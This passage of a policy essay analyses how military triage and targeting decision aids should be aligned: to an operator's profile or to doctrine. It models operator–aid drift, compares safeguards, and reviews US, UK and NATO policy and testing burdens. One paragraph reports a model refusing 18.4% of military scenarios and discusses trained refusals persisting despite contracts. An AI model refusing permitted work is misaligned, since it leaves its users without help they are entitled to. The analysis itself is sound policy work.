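No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked repeatedly. The study also can't show how long the influence lasts. It is still the closest evidence available that an aid can change a soldier's moral judgement. The cadets' reasons make it more worrying, because no more than 8% at either stage said they were just following the adviser, and most gave moral reasons, such as saving the most lives. A medic influenced in this way might sincerely describe the new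 view as their own, and a new profile would record it as the medic's.

An operator-aligned aid should influence its user less in this way, since it mostly recommends what the user would have done anyway. However, its mistakes may all be biased in the same direction. In tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o missed low targets more often than high ones, so a medic with low scores would keep getting some advice that pushes them towards the model's defaults.

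### A model of mutual adjustment

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how an aid and its operator could drift together. Let *o* be the operator's score on some attribute and *a* the aid's, both measured from the operator's first profile, so that both start at zero. In each period the operator moves 10% of the way towards the aid, the aid moves 20% of the way towards the operator, and outside pressure, such as combat, adds 0.02 to the operator:

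oₜ₊₁ = oₜ + 0.1(aₜ − oₜ) + 0.02

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + 0.2(oₜ − aₜ)

After 30 periods the operator is at about 0.42 and the aid at about 0.36. The gap between them settles at 0.067, so they seem well aligned, but both keep moving by about 0.013 per period without limit. (On a real scale they would stop at the end of it.)

If the makers hold the aid at zero, the operator's drift slows and then stops at a distance of 0.20, where the aid pulls the operator back by 0.02 per period and cancels the pressure.

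| The aid | Operator after 30 periods | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.60 | Keeps drifting |
| Updated every period | 0.42 | Keeps drifting |
| Reset to the operator every 10 periods | 0.39 | Keeps drifting |
| Frozen at the first profile | 0.19 | Settles at 0.20 |

The objection that operator-aligned aids allow unlimited drift therefore applies only to aids that are continually updated. A profile frozen at its first measurement limits drift just as a fixed protocol does, though the two may hold the operator's judgement at different points. Even an updated aid slows drift compared with having no aid, because it lags behind the operator. Its main fault is that it makes the effect of temporary pressure permanent. After the pressure stops, an operator with a frozen aid gradually returns to zero, but with an updated aid, the operator and the aid both settle at 0.40.

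The frozen aid limits drift only while it influences the operator. If the operator moves 5% of the way towards it each period instead of 10%, the drift settles at 0.40, and if the operator ignores it, nothing stops the drift. Under ITM's own hypothesis, the aid could lose this influence, because it matches its user less and less and may lose their trust. Operators in the model also never recover by themselves, whereas tired people usually do after sleeping. Nobody has measured the real rates for any military aid.

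### When doctrine is out of date

Supporters of operator alignment can reply that doctrine also becomes outdated. A manual may stay the same while the conditions it was written for change, as when cheap air defences made helicopter evacuation more dangerous in Ukraine. Some departures from doctrine are then corrections that soldiers have learned in the field. In battlefield triage, for example, the committee that writes the first-aid guidelines adopted a simpler method after responders had largely abandoned the formal tools.

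Even there, the responders' behaviour showed that the old tools were hard to use, but it did not show that casualties did better without them. A departure from doctrine is more likely to be a correction if medics still defend it when rested, and if units with no contact with each other arrived at it separately. The strongest evidence would be better results for casualties. However, a departure from the Geneva Conventions cannot count as a correction, and a shortcut that saves one unit time may endanger another that relies on the rule, as happened over Iraq.

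### Safeguards

No single safeguard deals with every kind of drift.

| Safeguard | Fatigue | Lasting change of values | A unit's habits | The aid's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen profile | Ignores it | Ignores it, even if considered | Ignores habits formed later | Limits it |
| Re-measurement when rested | Filters most of it out | Records it | Records them | Records it, unless the operator has had time away from the aid |
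| Alerts | Detect large effects | Detect it slowly | Miss habits older than the profile | Detect it only if the operator chooses before seeing the advice |
| Revising doctrine from the field | No effect | Little effect | Separates corrections from bad habits | Little effect |

Re-measuring the operator does little good by itself. In the model, resetting the aid every ten periods leaves the operator at 0.39, almost as far out as continual updating does. Someone has to compare the new profile with the first one, ask the medic about any large difference, and decide whether the aid should follow. A sensible time to do this is after leave, when the medic has slept and hasn't used the aid for a while.

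Alerts need many decisions to be reliable. Suppose a medic's profile shows that they prefer saving the most lives in 80% of two-option cases, and the software raises an alert if they do so in 11 or fewer of 20 real cases. Only about 1% of medics who hadn't changed would trigger it. But if a medic's true rate had fallen to 60%, the alert would detect the change only 40% of the time. With 60 cases and a similar rate of false alarms, it would detect the change nearly 90% of the time. Real casualties also vary more than test questions, so an alert might reflect an unusual week. It should lead to rest or a talk with a superior, and never to an automatic update of the profile.

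To keep the medic's judgement separate from the aid's, the software could sometimes have the medic enter a choice before it shows its own. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values side by side instead of one recommendation at a time, which might also weaken the aid's influence on the medic.

If medics in many units override the aid for the same reason, the doctrine may be at fault. A force needs someone with the authority to collect those reasons, check what happened to the casualties, and revise the protocol or explain why it stands. The Pentagon and the Air Force made hundreds of corrections to procedures and training after the Black Hawk shootdown had killed 26 people. A regular review of overrides could find some of the same faults earlier, and the revised rule would reach every unit instead of staying in one medic's profile.

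## What defence AI policy documents require

The main defence policies on AI set out who remains responsible, which laws apply and how much testing a system needs, but none states whose standard a decision aid should follow when experts disagree. Those who favour aligning aids to the operator and those who favour doctrine can both draw support from these policies, though mostly by inference and sometimes from the same phrase.

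### Does the American weapons directive cover decision aids?

The best-known text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover triage aids.

It is less clear whether the directive covers targeting aids. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, two former Pentagon officials divide military action into three stages: leaders decide to start an operation, staffs choose targets, and operators use weapons against them. The officials place decision aids in the second stage and conclude that they are "not weapon systems". On that reading, the directive may govern a missile but not the software that ranked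 its target first.

The directive applies to semi-autonomous functions inside weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so coverage depends on where the software runs. A program that ranks targets inside a missile launcher could be covered, but the same program on a headquarters screen would not be, even if the officer using it accepted the first suggestion every time.

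The directive's text may also have changed. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the January 2023 edition remains the safest guide to what the directive requires. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. If the new version addresses his question, it could be the first to deal with decision aids directly.

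### Commanders and operators

The 2023 text requires designers to let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left this wording unchanged, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation.

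The phrase also leaves open whose judgement counts. Supporters of operator alignment can argue that an aid should reflect the operator's judgement because the operator decides at the moment of firing. Supporters of doctrine can reply that commanders exercise their judgement beforehand, when they state their intent and approve the rules of engagement, and that an aid tuned to the operator may override that judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* finds that Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions to "military leaders and authorized personnel", which is just as ambiguous.

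Neither reading requires an aid to copy anyone. The directive protects people's ability to exercise judgement, and a profile only records how someone judged past cases. If a targeting officer delegates a strike to an aid tuned to their own profile, the aid may choose as the officer would have, but the officer has not judged this particular target. Supporters of aligning aids to the operator can answer that the officer exercised judgement by accepting the profile and choosing to delegate. That is reasonable, but a commander could say the same about approving the rules of engagement, so the answer doesn't favour aligning aids to the operator over aligning them to doctrine.

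The directive comes closest to naming an alignment target in a clause about limits. Weapons must complete an engagement within bounds of time, place and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If a weapon can't do so, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The clause doesn't cover cases where the commander and operator intend different things, as when the captain wants to hold the bridge for a stranded platoon and the brigade wants it destroyed. It also doesn't help choose between two targets that both fall within the limits. But its fallback would suit a layered aid, which could stop and request more input when the limits leave no acceptable option.

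The directive places the duty to follow the law of war, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. An operator-aligned weapon could therefore satisfy this clause if its operator reliably rejected unlawful suggestions, though that is a lot to expect of someone with seconds to decide.

A bill in Congress would place part of this duty on the systems themselves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Systems would have to comply with international law and rules of engagement, let humans intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. If the final law covers targeting aids, an aid whose profile could outweigh a rule of engagement would be hard to justify, while a layered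 aid would fit well. But the draft repeats the old ambiguity, because it gives "commanders and operators" together "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

### The five ethical principles

The AI ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 apply to AI in general, so they cover triage aids as well as weapons. In the table, the quoted words come from the principles and the last column is inference.

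| Principle | Words that matter | What seems to follow for decision aids |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Personnel answer for the aid whatever it is aligned to |
| Equitable | "minimize unintended bias" | Counts against a profile that favours the medic's own unit |
| Traceable | "transparent and auditable methodologies" | Easiest with a published protocol, possible with a profile that investigators can read |
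| Reliable | "explicit, well-defined uses" | Testing has to continue as protocols, profiles and models change |
| Governable | "unintended behavior" | Depends on the target the makers have already chosen |

"Governable" is the clearest example of how the principles depend on an alignment target they don't specify. It requires that personnel be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. Suppose an aid sends A, the comrade with the leg wound, ahead of B, the enemy prisoner who needs surgery. This is a malfunction if the aid is aligned to protocol, but if it is faithfully tuned to a medic who favours comrades, its makers intended this behaviour and the principle gives no reason to switch it off.

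"Unintended bias" has a similar gap. A builder who knowingly copies a medic's loyalty to comrades could claim that the bias is intended and therefore allowed. The wording permits this reading, though it is a poor reading of a principle called "equitable". The Geneva Conventions prohibit such bias in triage, which is a reason to set the limits from law before turning to ethical principles.

The principles formally remain in force. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's approach to carrying them out. NSPM-11 also calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). "Steerable" could describe any aid that responds to its settings, whether those settings come from a medic's profile or a medical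 command's protocol.

### Any lawful use

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". GAO reports that under the strategy, the term involves using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and that a model's objectivity becomes a primary criterion for buying it.

Objectivity is a sensible requirement for an aid's facts, such as whether a casualty is bleeding, but it can't settle a choice on which experts disagree because they value different things. Read literally, the requirement might count against tuning a model to one medic's values, but it would count equally against a baseline aid, which has built-in priorities that nobody chose.

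The strategy's emphasis on lawfulness is more useful, but lawfulness is only the outermost layer of the design and gives an aid no way to rank the lawful options.

The same strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't in statute, as Kane and Chaudhry explain. The board can't waive a treaty or an act of Congress, but it might waive an internal rule, such as one requiring separate tests for each operator profile. The Senate bill therefore has some importance even where it repeats existing policy, because it would write the directive's review process into law.

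### Developers' usage rules

A company that supplies a model may have its own rules about what customers can do with it. Like rules of engagement, these prohibit some uses without ranking the rest. They further limit what an aid can do, and could conflict with the limits the force has set.

Developers can impose such limits by contract or train them into the model. A model trained to refuse some requests may keep refusing them even after the Pentagon renegotiates the contract. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the *WARBENCH* scenarios, which suggests how much trained refusals could affect a military user. An aid's makers would have to test for refusals even if the contract allowed every lawful use.

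A developer can argue that it knows better than its customers what its model can't do reliably, and that the law may lag behind the technology. The Pentagon's best reply is about legitimacy, since a company's managers don't answer to voters or to a military chain of command for how a war is fought. A more practical reply is that if suppliers each have their own rules, two units with the same orders could have one aid that helps and another that refuses.

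This disagreement became public in 2026. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the dispute was partly about definitions, because Anthropic's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" were different categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions.

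On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The change made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's rules, but it didn't establish whether a developer's limits or the military's wishes should prevail in general.

The dispute decided even less about what decision aids should be aligned to. Both sides were arguing about which uses a supplier may forbid. Anthropic's two limits do not concern triage, and they would not obviously stop an officer from using a ranked list of targets and making the final choice. The dispute left open whether a permitted aid should rank options by the operator's values or the commander's intent, and the Pentagon could get that wrong with any of the eight suppliers.

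NSPM-11 also contains provisions on disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. If these provisions stop suppliers from changing a model without the government's agreement, they would help keep an aid's alignment stable. An update meant to make a model more cautious could change how it scores risky options for every operator at once.

### Britain, NATO and the international texts

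The UK Ministry of Defence has five ethical principles for AI, which Lee and colleagues list as human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in November 2024, turns them into duties for teams that develop and use AI. It covers defence AI generally, so unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to a triage aid.

The principle of "human-centricity" requires the ministry to assess how AI affects humans in general, including casualties as well as operators. Lee and colleagues considered medics, casualties, commanders and affected civilians when they applied it to the ATRACT triage drone. A design that pleased the medic but disadvantaged the prisoner would not be human-centred.

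ATRACT satisfies the responsibility principle by leaving the final decision to the medic. That works for any aid that only gives advice, whether it is aligned to the operator or to doctrine. If the medic had delegated the decision to the aid, it is harder to see how the aid could satisfy the principle, unless the medic or a commander had accepted responsibility for the delegation in advance. The research team avoided this problem by ruling out higher levels of autonomy for this version, though they expect later systems to have them.

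NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. "Lawfulness" supports a layer of hard legal limits, and "traceability" supports keeping the records an inquiry would need. The rest are close to the Pentagon's principles and have the same gaps. Two allies could follow all six even if one aligned its aids to individual medics and the other to a protocol, so the principles do little to make coalition units consistent.

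REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, has produced non-binding declarations. Under the one governments endorsed in Seoul in 2024, humans remain responsible and accountable for how armed forces use AI. Like the NATO principles, it does not determine which human's values a decision aid should follow.

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision aids can inform people but holds that they shouldn't replace the human judgements the law of war requires. For targeting, this position counts against delegating a proportionality decision to any aid, including one tuned to the best military lawyer in the force. It is more compatible with an aid that shows a commander the expected harm, the age of the data and the options the rules exclude. The position deals mainly with the use of force and doesn't directly address a medic who lets software choose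 between two wounded soldiers with equally urgent needs.

### Approving an aid with many versions

Testing rules affect the choice of alignment target more than any of the ethical principles do. A protocol-aligned aid has one version for the whole force, so testers can examine it once and repeat the tests whenever the protocol or the model changes. An operator-aligned aid may behave differently for each user.

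Testing a separate version of an aid for each operator can add a lot of work. If an aid makes no serious errors in 300 independent test cases, testers can be about 95% confident that its serious error rate on similar cases is below 1%. Showing the same for a separate version for each of 75 medics would take 22,500 cases. Testers would have to repeat these tests for each new model, which would be hard to do within the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting it.

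Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that already has senior approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ so much that they "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". By analogy, a force could approve a range of profiles, which would be more practical than approving each one. A new medic could start using the aid at once if their profile fell within the range, but would otherwise need a fresh review or a different aid. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a device together with the device itself.

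Whether anyone can test a whole range of profiles depends on how the aid works. If a profile has four attributes with five permitted levels each, there are 625 possible profiles. Running them all on 300 cases would produce 187,500 recommendations, too many for experts to read. But if each case has five options, there are only 1,500 options to judge. With a selection formula like that of Adams and colleagues, the model scores those options once. Experts mark each option as acceptable or not, and a short program finds every profile that would lead to an unacceptable choice.

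Testing only the extreme profiles would miss some recommendations. When three casualties score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on saving the most lives, the aid recommends the second only for profiles in the middle of the range.

This shortcut doesn't work for an aid that puts the profile in the model's prompt, because the profile may change the model's assessment of the case, including its estimate of who will survive. Testers would have to run the aid with each profile, several times if the answers vary.

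An operator's preferences would be much easier to approve in a layered aid than in one that doesn't limit their effect. If the aid builds its list of permitted options without access to the operator's profile, testers can concentrate on whether that list is right. When every option on the list is acceptable in a given case, no profile can produce an unacceptable recommendation in that case. Testers would still need to check the aid's facts, and that the software can't recommend an option that isn't on the list.

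Updating profiles is a further difficulty. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to test changes to a weapon after its initial operational trials, and the "reliable" principle calls for testing throughout an AI system's life. A profile that adjusted itself after every casualty would never be the version that testers examined. The directive doesn't bind triage aids, but the same reasoning applies to them and favours keeping a profile fixed until someone re-measures the operator and checks that the result is still within the approved range.

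A protocol-aligned aid still takes a lot of work to test properly. SALT leaves two questions to judgement, and a language model may answer them differently when a medic changes the wording. An operator-aligned aid has the same problem, and its tests must also cover the differences between profiles.

### How far the Pentagon has carried out its policies

Requirements need people to enforce them. By February 2026, the responsible AI division of the Pentagon's chief AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's (2026) report on GAO's findings, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The council meant to resolve problems across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

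GAO counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February, or 126 for each person in the division. That ratio overstates the division's burden because the armed services and agencies are responsible for applying the policy to their own systems. Much of the policy's effect therefore depends on whether they do so.

GAO asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four of the ten uses said that no requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten cases can't establish how common these gaps are. For an operator-aligned aid, continuous monitoring would be one of the few ways to notice that a profile no longer fitted its user.

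GAO recommended that the chief AI office fill its staffing needs and define the council's roles and how often it meets. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and existing programmes continue unchanged. The new name doesn't add staff or testing rules, and programme managers still have no policy on whose values a decision aid should follow.
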